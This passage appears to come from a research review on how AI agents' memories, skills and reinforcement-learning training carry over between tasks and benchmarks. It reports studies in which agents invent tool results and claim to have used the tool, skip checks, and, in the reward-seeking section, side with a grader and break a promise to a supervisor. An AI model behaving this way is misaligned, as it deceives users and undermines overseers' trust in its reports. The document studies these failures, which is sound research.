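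Deletion helped when the harness could check results against the correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has, and mostly hurt when the harness relied on a language model to judge them.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains from deletion to the removal of records that cause "misaligned experience replay". The tasks in these records closely resemble new ones, but the agent's output differs from the stored output, so the records make poor examples. Comparing the similarity of tasks and outputs would miss the bug-fixing agent's error. If the agent retrieves its old repair and repairs the date function again, both the tasks and the outputs are very similar, so the case looks like successful experience-following. Deletion could still remove the record, but only after several bad results, and only if the evaluator marks a repair as wrong when the maintainer wanted a test.

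### Memories from other kinds of coding

Those agents reused experience from the same kind of work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience carries over between six coding benchmarks, which range from contest problems to repairing repositories and replicating astrophysics papers. For each benchmark, the harness put three memories in the agent's system prompt, all drawn from the other benchmarks.

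They stored the memories in four formats. A trajectory holds every command and its output. A workflow holds a goal and the key commands. A summary explains in a paragraph what happened and why. An insight gives general advice without file names or other details. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved in at least one of three tries.

| Benchmark | No memory | Trajectory | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
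|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.920 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| Aider Polyglot | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.460 | 0.470 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.360 |
| ReplicationBench | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.189 |
| MLGym-Bench | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| All tasks | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.560 |

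Insights did best overall, but the differences come from few tasks. Judging from the scores, insights raised the total from 257 to 275 of 491 tasks. Trajectories also raised the total slightly, but they lowered scores on two benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs, where the number of solved tasks fell from 28 to 24 of 89. The gain on MLGym-Bench looks large but is only one task out of 12. On first tries alone, insights raised the overall score only from 0.435 to 0.454. Two other models also improved with insights, by 2.6 and 1.8 points, so the benefit of insights is probably real but small.

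The memories helped mostly by giving the agent work habits. GPT-5 classified the cases where insights turned a failure into a success and attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to algorithms from other tasks. In one case, the insight to write quick tests for small fixes, which came from a contest problem, helped the agent repair Django, a web framework.

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and sorted the causes into three kinds of negative transfer. They describe the first two failures below without saying which kind each belongs to, so the kinds they are paired with here are approximate.

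- **Domain-mismatched anchoring:** an irrelevant memory that looks similar leads the agent to false assumptions. On a C++ exercise, the agent retrieved a workflow for creating a single file in the language R. It overwrote the existing C++ files in the same way, without checking how they were organised.
- **False validation confidence:** a memory about checking makes the agent trust a superficial check. One insight advised confirming that the data and model files existed before a long experiment. The agent used it to justify a short trial run, although the task was to improve a maze-solving program and deliver five trained versions.
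- **Misapplied best practice:** the agent applies a good habit where the new task rules it out. The leap-year job would be an example if an insight such as "keep editing until the tests pass" led the agent to repair the code.

On three of the benchmarks, retrieving memories by plain text similarity worked better than having a language model rewrite or select them, although all three kinds suggest that better rewriting or selection would help. Text similarity scored 0.630, compared with 0.608 when the model rewrote the memories for the new task and 0.598 when it chose among 20 candidates. Without memory the score was 0.584. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to know before a long task begins which knowledge it will need.

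### Skills from whole tasks and from subtasks

A memory can also cover too much of the old task. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy et al., 2026) compared skills that agents wrote after a whole task with skills they wrote after each subtask. It tested 11 models on AppWorld (a simulation of everyday apps), OfficeBench (office documents) and KramaBench (data analysis). Each skill was either a text note or a Python function, and the harness retrieved up to five at a time by text similarity.

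| Agent and its skills | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works straight through, one skill per task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Plans subtasks, one skill per subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Whole-task skills lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and by 4.1 points when written as code. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as code. These differences are modest, but rerunning four models with the tasks in a different order produced effects of similar size in the same direction.

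The two agents also work differently, which could have explained the result, so Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the agent that works straight through. With two of the models, that agent scored 9.9 points higher on average using the subtask skills than using its own whole-task skills.

One AppWorld task was to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart. The function for the whole task kept the product keyword as its default value. The skills for the subtasks covered logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order, none of which depends on the product.

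The worst failure was that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose success rate on AppWorld fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with whole-task code skills. In 69% of tasks, it called the retrieved function once and ended the session within two steps. This model alone accounts for nearly half of the 4.1-point average drop. Whole-task code skills also lowered the AppWorld success rate of the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 68.1% to 52.3%, whereas subtask code skills raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%.

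In every condition, about three quarters or more of the skills came from tasks the agent had failed. The proportion was similar for whole-task and subtask skills, so it doesn't by itself explain why whole-task skills did worse. But learning from failed tasks may harm whole-task skills more, because they include whatever went wrong in the run. A failed task can still contain several subtasks that went well, and skills drawn from those are sound.

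### A score for how reusable a skill is

Feng and colleagues propose estimating a skill's value from text alone. Let c₁ to c_N be the cosine similarities between the skill's description and each of N tasks.

*Specificity* is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other:

specificity = Pr[max c_j ≥ cos(t_i, t_k)]

*Abstractness* measures how evenly the similarities spread over the tasks. The formula divides each c_j by 0.1 and applies softmax, which turns the results into positive shares p_j that add up to 1. Then

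abstractness = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j) ÷ N

This is 1 if the skill is equally similar to every task and close to 1/N if it resembles only one. The utility score is specificity × abstractness.

Take four tasks, with invented similarities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 between the six pairs.

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order every weightlifting bench in the cart | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
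| Place an order for the items in the cart | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Check your work | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The middle skill's closest similarity is 0.6, which is at least as high as the similarities of five of the six pairs, so its specificity is 5/6.

Agents succeeded more often on tasks where they had retrieved higher-scoring skills. To test whether the skills caused this, the researchers split each library at its median score and reran the same tasks with one half at a time. Agents did better with the high-scoring half in all six comparisons. With whole-task skills on AppWorld, their success rate was 15.4% with the high-scoring half and 10.2% with the low-scoring half. With subtask skills the margins were only 0.9 to 2.5 points, so the score seems most useful for removing weak skills from a poor library.

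It can't detect conflicting requirements because it uses the same kind of text similarity as retrieval. For example, the instruction "Edit the code until the tests pass" would score well in a repository where half the requests are for repairs and half are for reproductions, even though it conflicts with the reproduction requests.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether more abstract memories and skills are always better. Kim and colleagues offer a proof that they are, but it assumes that a memory's specific details are just noise in a new task. In Feng and colleagues' data, the subtask agent's success rises with abstractness and then falls. The results probably differ because Feng and colleagues' skills came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so details such as how to log in to an app were still correct.

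### Lessons from failed tasks

Whether a lesson helps on its source task is a poor predictor of whether it will help on other tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents streams of tasks that the agents had failed three times. The agents started with no memory and learned only from further failures, without correct answers or feedback from the graders. Three systems stored the lessons as memories, a skill document or guidance in the harness.

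When the agents retried the failed tasks with the new lessons, they solved some. On held-out tasks they improved little, and some agents got worse. This "repair–generalization gap" persisted over a stream of 800 household tasks. An agent can fail a task several times and still solve it occasionally, so some retries might have succeeded without any lesson, and the repair rates may overstate how much the lessons helped.

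Many of the lessons were wrong. The percentages below are for GPT-5.6 Sol in ALFWorld, a household simulation, but the examples come from the whole study. One update could contain several errors.

| Error in the lesson | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a bad action | Treats a search that used up the budget as a good strategy | 21% |
| Blames the wrong cause | Takes filters on the wrong page as proof of reaching the right category | 31% |
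| Drops a condition | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 26% |
| Gives harmful instructions | Escalate after three failed explanations, even if repairs remain | 24% |

A correct method causes negative transfer when a condition on its use is dropped. But removing errors wasn't enough to make lessons transfer reliably. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified, agents repaired slightly more source tasks in all five set-ups, but in four of them did no better on held-out tasks than with no lessons. The verified lessons were still tied to particular steps of the source tasks.

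Lessons from successful runs transferred better than lessons from failed ones, and they helped more than grader feedback or extra attempts at the failed task. However, the comparison is confounded by difficulty, because the successful runs came from easier tasks, which the agent had solved in all three preliminary attempts. Lessons from hard tasks may transfer poorly partly because those tasks are unusual.

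### The same memories help one target and hurt another

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared storing an agent's experience in the model's input with storing it in the model's weights. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings: one code repository, file-handling tasks in AppWorld, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task.

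Without experience, the agent averaged 28.8%. Including earlier attempts in its input raised the average to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Full records of earlier attempts are therefore very useful when the next task comes from the same setting.

Having old attempts in its input also made the agent skip checks. It spent less time looking up how the apps or the repository worked, which was usually harmless, but it also increasingly submitted database queries without trying them first. Reinforcement learning restored many of these trial queries while keeping the time saved on lookups. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways. In one run with old attempts but no reinforcement learning, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished. In a run with both, it correctly worked out $29.75 and read back its requests before finishing.

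Mirtaheri and colleagues then moved memories between settings. Memories from the laboratory and the database raised success on the code repository and lowered it on AppWorld. AppWorld memories also raised success on the repository, and repository memories lowered it on AppWorld. These results come from one small model and one set of adapted agents, so they may not generalise, but they show that a memory can't simply be labelled good or bad. Its effect may depend on how well the agent does without memory. The agent solved about 13% of the repository tasks and 58% of the AppWorld tasks without memory, so it had much more to lose on AppWorld. Feng and colleagues likewise found that whole-task skills helped mainly where success without them was very low.

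### Adapting a memory before the agent sees it

In some cases a small edit makes a harmful memory useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents complete records of successful ALFWorld tasks, written in an older command format. Success fell from 72.4% to 20.1% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 87.3% to 69.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Rewriting 19 of the 877 lines in the current format raised success to 82.1% with the smaller model and 88.1% with the larger one.

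MATE edits retrieved memories before the agent uses them. It removes old instructions, extracts each action with the conditions before it and the effect after it, and rewrites any command that exactly matches a known old form. It then trims the result to a fixed length. For tasks that need long-range planning, it lists the constraints the plan must satisfy. None of these steps requires another call to a language model.

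MATE reached 81.3% and 93.3% with about a tenth of the text. Most of the benefit came from rewriting the commands, since the smaller model's success fell to 51.5% without that step. A bare list of the corrected actions did almost as well as the full method. When the records already used the current format, raw records did better than MATE, with 79.9% against 76.9%. They were also better for planning trips, where the larger model met all the requirements in 11.3% of cases, against 6.4% with MATE.

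This is an extreme case of experience becoming outdated because the tools changed. It could be solved because somebody knew how the old commands corresponded to the new ones. That may explain why rewriting worked here and not for Kim and colleagues, whose language model had to guess what an unfamiliar task would need. Neither approach is designed to detect that the maintainer now wants a failing test. Correcting the commands in the old repair record would only make it easier to repeat the repair.

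### Does memory from other domains help on balance?

Several studies report clear benefits from reuse. In *MUSE* (2026), memories from one scientific coding benchmark raised correctness on another from 44.3% to 62.1%, close to the 66.4% achieved with memories from the second benchmark itself. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) reports gains in all six pairs of domains it tested, averaging 3.9 points. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), experience with household tasks helped several memory methods with science experiments, though the gains varied widely. *LifeMem* (2026) reports mixed results. General skills from retail customer service carried over to airline customer service, but raw records did not.

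These results are compatible with the harmful ones, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- **What the agent stores.** Advice and short procedures usually transferred better than complete records, which did best when the tasks shared tools and a command format.
- **How it treats failures.** Kim and colleagues had a language model separate failed runs from successful ones and wrote up the failures as patterns to avoid. Feng and colleagues used one set of instructions for both.
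- **How far the tasks are apart.** The two benchmarks in *MUSE* belong to the same field, whereas a record of database queries has little to offer an agent that is sorting photos.
- **Whether learning continues.** In *From Memory to Skills*, agents kept learning in the target domain before the test, which gave them a chance to correct what they had brought with them.

Also, the researchers in each of the four favourable studies tested a memory system they had designed, while Feng and colleagues and Mirtaheri and colleagues mainly compared general approaches. I expect general advice from other domains to give a small average gain, and complete records to have unpredictable effects outside the setting they came from.

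We can't infer much about the leap-year job from an average gain, though. Habits such as inspecting files and testing changes suit nearly every task in these benchmarks, so a memory that encourages them will score well. None of these experiments deliberately tests a memory on a request that looks the same as the original task but requires the opposite. A developer could easily run that test by giving the agent its old repair record, asking for a reproduction, and comparing the result with what the agent does without the record.

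## Studies that train an agent in one environment and test it in another

Habits learned in training are in the model's weights, so they can affect every later task and are harder to remove than a misleading memory or skill, which a developer can delete. To see how training for one kind of work changes performance on another, researchers train an agent in one environment and test it in several others.

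### Two ways of training and one way of comparing

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy recorded sessions, usually only successful ones, so few examples show what to do after an error. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, an automatic check called a grader scores them, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The three studies of small models below all use an RL method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Every action in attempt i receives the weight

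Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Suppose the bug-fixing agent attempts a repair eight times and the tests pass twice, earning a reward of 1 each time and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so actions in the two successes get a weight of about +1.73 and all other actions −0.58. Actions that contributed nothing to a success get the same positive weight as those that caused it. If the agent edited the code without reading the request, and the request happened to be for a repair, training strengthens that habit too.

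Researchers arrange the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. From each cell, they subtract the untrained model's score in the same test environment to see what training changed. The diagonal then shows how much the agent improved in the environment it was trained in. A negative number anywhere else means that training in one environment made the agent worse in another, which is called negative transfer.

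### Small average gains in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, filled in such a matrix for two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The five environments were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (simple instructions in a grid world). These are the changes in the larger model's scores, in points:

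| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Training raised the larger model's score by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3.44 points in the others. The smaller model gained an average of 51 and 3.32 points. But when tested in an environment other than the one it was trained in, the larger model's score fell in 5 of the 20 pairings of training and test environments, and the smaller model's fell in 7 of 20.

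Training on SearchQA helped most with shopping, raising the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box and then struggled to find the relevant details on the results page. After training, it searched for the key details and picked the right product. But shopping training improved the search score by only 2.1 points. Any measure of similarity between two environments is the same in both directions, so similarity alone can't predict how much an agent will gain.

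The worst loss was also on WebShop, where training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI, unlike the other environments, lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the score fell because the agent came to depend on that list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

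In one example, an agent trained on household tasks got stuck in a loop on a SearchQA question. It kept sending nearly identical queries, got the same results each time and eventually failed. An agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but made its queries more specific and recovered. The example shows that household training didn't teach the agent to refine its queries after a failed search. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, which may loop as well, so it doesn't show that household training caused the loop. After household training, SearchQA scores fell by only 1.6 points on average.

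### Which environments do the least damage

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) had less encouraging results with Llama-3.1-8B. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, they trained it with RL in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). Success fell in 16 of 18 comparisons.

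Part of the reason is that their models started with higher success rates, which left more room for a drop. The original Llama almost never succeeded on WebShop, so they first gave it 20 updates of RL there, which raised its success rate to 34.4%. Later training on ALFWorld lowered this to 15.2%, so the model forgot a skill it had recently learned. Other losses can't be explained this way. The same starting model had no special training on ALFWorld, yet its success rate there fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after more training on WebShop.

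They made a second starting model by fine-tuning Llama on recorded sessions from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows the results after RL, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| RL environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
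| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training in an environment harms performance in other environments less if its observations contain more information and its tasks need more planning. They measure information by the number of characters and planning by the number of steps, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Realism and similar wording seemed to matter less. ALFWorld resembles ScienceWorld far more than Sokoban does, but agents trained on Sokoban had a 13.0% success rate in ScienceWorld, compared with 10.0% for agents trained on ALFWorld.

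Four environments are too few to establish this. Three of the step counts lie within two steps of each other, and counting each failure as 50 steps makes the measure depend on how weak the starting model was. Training on the environment with the largest gain also caused the largest losses elsewhere, so the damage might come from learning more. The study checked this by training longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than after ALFWorld training. The amount learned therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain all of the difference.

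They also changed the amount of information directly, by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room. The goal, the actions and the rewards stayed the same. Average success in the other environments rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points in all six comparisons, while success in the training environment changed little.

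This is better evidence than the correlation, but it supports adding irrelevant text as a remedy more than it supports a shortage of information as the explanation. With the second starting model, the added text helped training on WebShop most, by 4.4 points, although WebShop's observations were already long. It helped training on ALFWorld, which had the shortest observations, by only 1.2 points. If a shortage of information were the main problem, ALFWorld should have gained the most. The irrelevant text may instead teach the agent to pick out what matters for the task.

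Written reasoning can help more in a new environment than in the one used for training. After ALFWorld training, an agent that reasoned step by step in writing succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while one trained and tested without written reasoning succeeded on 1.0%. On ALFWorld, the gap was much smaller, at 82.5% against 73.2%. A developer who tested only on ALFWorld would have underestimated the benefit of written reasoning.

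### Familiar questions with changed rules

The environments in these matrices differ in both appearance and requirements, so they seldom isolate the bug-fixing agent's error. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating it with OpenAgent, a set of tests for tool-using agents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use 12 tools to answer questions about details such as the phone numbers, distances and ticket prices of places in Beijing. One copy learned from recorded sessions and another through RL. The training set had 6,050 questions and the test set 880, drawn from separate parts of the database.

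They consider four kinds of shift, which may affect:

- the user's request, for example by adding irrelevant background or leaving out a necessary detail
- the tools, by changing their names, their behaviour or the order in which they work
- the observations, when a tool returns an error, an empty result or new instructions
- the whole domain, by turning map questions into medical ones while keeping the same chain of lookups

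Three of the tests on tools keep the surface and change a rule.

In the "semantic trap", a familiar tool keeps its name, but its description rules out its old use. For example, the distance tool now returns only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai and is meant for testing connections. A new tool with an unfamiliar name does the original job. An agent that reads the descriptions should switch to the new tool.

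Another test changes the price multiplier in a description from 0.5 to 0.1. In training, the tool for adult tickets returned half the original price, so the agent had to divide by 0.5 to recover the original. In the test, one supervised agent received a discounted price of 18.8 and correctly wrote that it had to divide by 0.1, but it answered 94 instead of 188. Lv and colleagues interpret this as a return to the old 0.5, but 94 is 18.8 divided by 0.2, which was the multiplier for child tickets.

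The third change reverses the order of the lookups. In training, the agents used a place's name to find its coordinates, and the coordinates to find its phone number. In the test, they have to use the name to find the phone number, and the phone number to find the coordinates. The descriptions state the new order, but the agents often acted as if the old order still applied.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the end of training. Where the researchers changed three tools, one at a time, the figure is the average.

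| Test | Untrained | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Description rules out a familiar tool | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Adult-price multiplier changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Order of lookups reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tool returns nothing, though another would work | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
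| Medical domain | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Many of the 880 questions never needed the changed tool, so the lower scores understate how often agents failed when they did need it.

Both trained agents still beat the untrained model on every row, so their final accuracy doesn't show negative transfer in the strict sense. But it did appear earlier in training, when the supervised agent got 13.4% right with the order reversed after 400 updates, against 20.2% for the untrained model. The supervised agent's score then jumped from 15.1% at 600 updates to 39.7% at 800, which is hard to explain without repeated training runs.

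The tool calls are better evidence of reuse. In the semantic trap, the supervised agent called the forbidden tool at an average rate of 17.7%, compared with 3.7% for the untrained model and 3.8% for the RL agent. Supervised training, but not RL, therefore made the agent more likely to repeat a forbidden action. The RL agent's accuracy still fell by 23 points in this test, probably not only because of reuse.

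### How the two training methods fail

The supervised agent often continued as if every tool call had worked. When the distance tool's output showed that it was unavailable and no other tool could replace it, the agent made up a distance and claimed to have used the tool. When another tool's output showed that a setting had changed from 2 to 3, the agent mentioned the change, invented a meaning for it and looked up an irrelevant phone number.

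The RL agent usually noticed errors. It followed a clear instruction to use another tool, which is why it lost little accuracy in that test. But when a task had become impossible, it often still gave an answer. In one case, it acknowledged that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, since every training question had an answer and refusing was never rewarded. That makes sense, although the recordings used for supervised training also had no impossible tasks. The untrained model correctly refused 12.2% of impossible tasks, and the supervised agent only 0.2%.

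Another test added a shortcut, a new tool that did the work of two old ones. Calls to the new tool averaged 15.2% for the untrained model, 8.5% for the RL agent and 0.8% for the supervised agent. Accuracy barely fell because the longer method still worked, as in Luchins's critical problems.

RL looks better overall, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the RL agent met errors during its own attempts while the supervised agent saw only clean recordings. Lv and colleagues tested how much the recordings mattered by replacing 30% of them with altered ones, a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning. Some altered recordings contain an unexpected message followed by a suitable correction, some end in a fatal error and a refusal, and others have renamed tools and reworded descriptions.

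The table shows the effect after 800 updates. The middle columns give the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary questions, so −50% means that accuracy was half as high. The semantic trap here involves only the adult-price tool.

| Recordings | Semantic trap | Error message names a replacement | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4% | −45.3% | 0.2% |
| All three alterations | −4.1% | −5.3% | 99.6% |
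| Unexpected messages only | −30.1% | −3.2% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | 2.1% |

Most of the fixes taught the agent only what the recordings showed. Recordings of refusals taught it to refuse, and recordings of unexpected messages taught it to respond to them. The recordings with renamed tools were an exception. Seeing the same function under several names seems to have taught the agent to read descriptions, which helped when a familiar name was misleading, even though these recordings apparently contained no forbidden tools. TPNLL, the training penalty for ignoring the task, instead changes the request while keeping the recorded action.

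Two figures in the comparison don't match the detailed results. For clean recordings, the comparison gives a loss of 45.3% when an error message names a replacement, but the detailed results give losses of 21% to 41%. The comparison also reports that altered recordings reduced the loss under a reversed order from 28.0% to 9.8%. In the detailed results, however, 28.0% is the loss for the medical domain and the loss for the reversed order is 51.8%, so it is unclear which problem the method repaired. The paper also doesn't report how often the improved agent refuses tasks it could do, which matters because an agent that refuses too readily would also score well on impossible tasks.

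### Does more varied training solve the problem?

The usual advice is to train on a wider range of tasks, and in one respect this works well. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly higher than after training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mix of them.

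An agent can learn several tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, but training in another environment can still lower its score on a task it never trained on. After training on TextCraft, the model scored 38.3 on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI lowered its score to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 points higher on ALFWorld than one trained in the opposite order.

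As in CoinRun, varied training should help most when it includes tasks where the intended rule works and the shortcut fails. For example, if some training tasks ask the agent to reproduce a bug, an agent that edits code until the tests pass gets no reward on them, provided the grader checks for a failing test and unchanged code.

But an agent trained on this mixture can still learn a different rule, which is to work out what the grader rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent can do both jobs perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the maintainer wants. It may fail on a requirement that nobody checks, such as the requirement that the new test fail for the right reason. Training can't penalise this strategy if it earns the same reward as following the maintainer's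 intentions.

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they reversed these preferences. The researchers put this information in training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may suspect a test. Both copies then received a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

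They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 points over the training run. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

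The results from Højmark and colleagues are good evidence that RL can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. They don't show that task variety causes this, because the study compared stages of one training run, not runs with more and less varied tasks.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explain why diverse training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a training run has 100 useful updates. If the run uses a single environment, a trick that works only there could receive all 100. If it is spread over 100 environments, each local trick gets about one update, but reward-seeking can benefit from all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore become the dominant strategy even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough.

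Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several RL set-ups and models, but support for it doesn't establish how strong this effect is in a company's full training run.

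By the same reasoning, more variety should favour good general habits, such as reading the request carefully and checking a result before reporting it, because they work in many environments. Variety should weaken local tricks, but whether careful reading or reward-seeking replaces them depends on the cases where the request and the grader disagree. In those cases, training rewards whatever the grader accepts. For example, if developers added requests to reproduce a bug but the grader accepted any failing test, the agent would learn to produce any failing test, whether or not it reproduced the bug. Developers need better graders as well as more tasks, especially for safe conduct, which Slutzky and colleagues found harder to carry over to new environments than ability.

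### From small models to frontier models

The transfer studies trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in one environment or a handful. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts current RL for agents at about a million environments, with large runs using more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Training on a grid-world game is therefore unlikely to make a company's latest model lose its ability to do shopping tasks.

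Even among the small models, the details changed with model size. Training on BabyAI raised WebShop scores at one size and lowered them at another. A cell of the matrix is therefore a poor basis for predicting what the same training would do to a much larger model.

The gaps in training data that OpenAgent exposes are more likely to matter for models of any size. If refusing never earns a reward in training, that training does not encourage a larger model to refuse any more than a smaller one, although the larger model's earlier training may still lead it to refuse. The same patterns appeared when Lv and colleagues replaced their simulated distance tool with a commercial map service and retrained both agents, but that test still used a small model and short questions.

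The evidence on reward-seeking comes from a much larger model, o3, but that model dates from 2025, and the checkpoints had not been through the safety training that precedes release. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies use more RL and models learn more about how they are trained. A direct test would be to train copies of one large model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments, then compare how they behave when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

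## Comparisons of the same agent software across benchmarks

An agent can become specialised even if nobody retrains its model, because developers also adjust its harness to the tasks they test it on. If those tasks are all repairs, a rule that keeps the loop running until every test passes will raise the score, so the developer will keep it. But the same rule stops the agent from finishing with the failing test that the maintainer wants in the leap-year job.

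This is a form of overfitting, in which tuning improves performance on the examples it uses by exploiting details that other examples lack. Researchers check for it by running the tuned harness unchanged on another benchmark.

### Fitting by hand and by automatic search

A developer who tunes a harness by hand runs the agent on a benchmark, reads the failed sessions, adds a line to the prompt or a check to the control loop, and keeps whatever raises the score. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that developers often do this on parts of SWE-bench, a collection of real change requests from Python repositories, and so risk unintentionally fitting the harness to its peculiarities. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best success rate on the human-checked version rose from 4.4% to 97% by September 2026. The scores alone can't show how much of that rise came from better models and how much from harnesses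 that suit the benchmark.

SWE-bench Multimodal, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues published in 2024, has 617 tasks from 17 JavaScript libraries, and every task involves at least one image. Harnesses that had done well on the Python tasks scored poorly, partly because some located code with tools that could only read Python. SWE-agent, whose search and editing commands work in any language, solved 12% of the tasks, and the next best system solved 6%. The images also made the tasks harder, so the change of language only partly explains the low scores.

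Harness evolution uses automatic search to do the developer's work of repeatedly testing and revising the harness. A model attempts a set of tasks, then a second model (the proposer) reads the scores and session records and rewrites the harness. The search keeps the version with the highest score. In Meta-Harness, a widely tested method, the proposer can read the code, scores and records of every earlier version.

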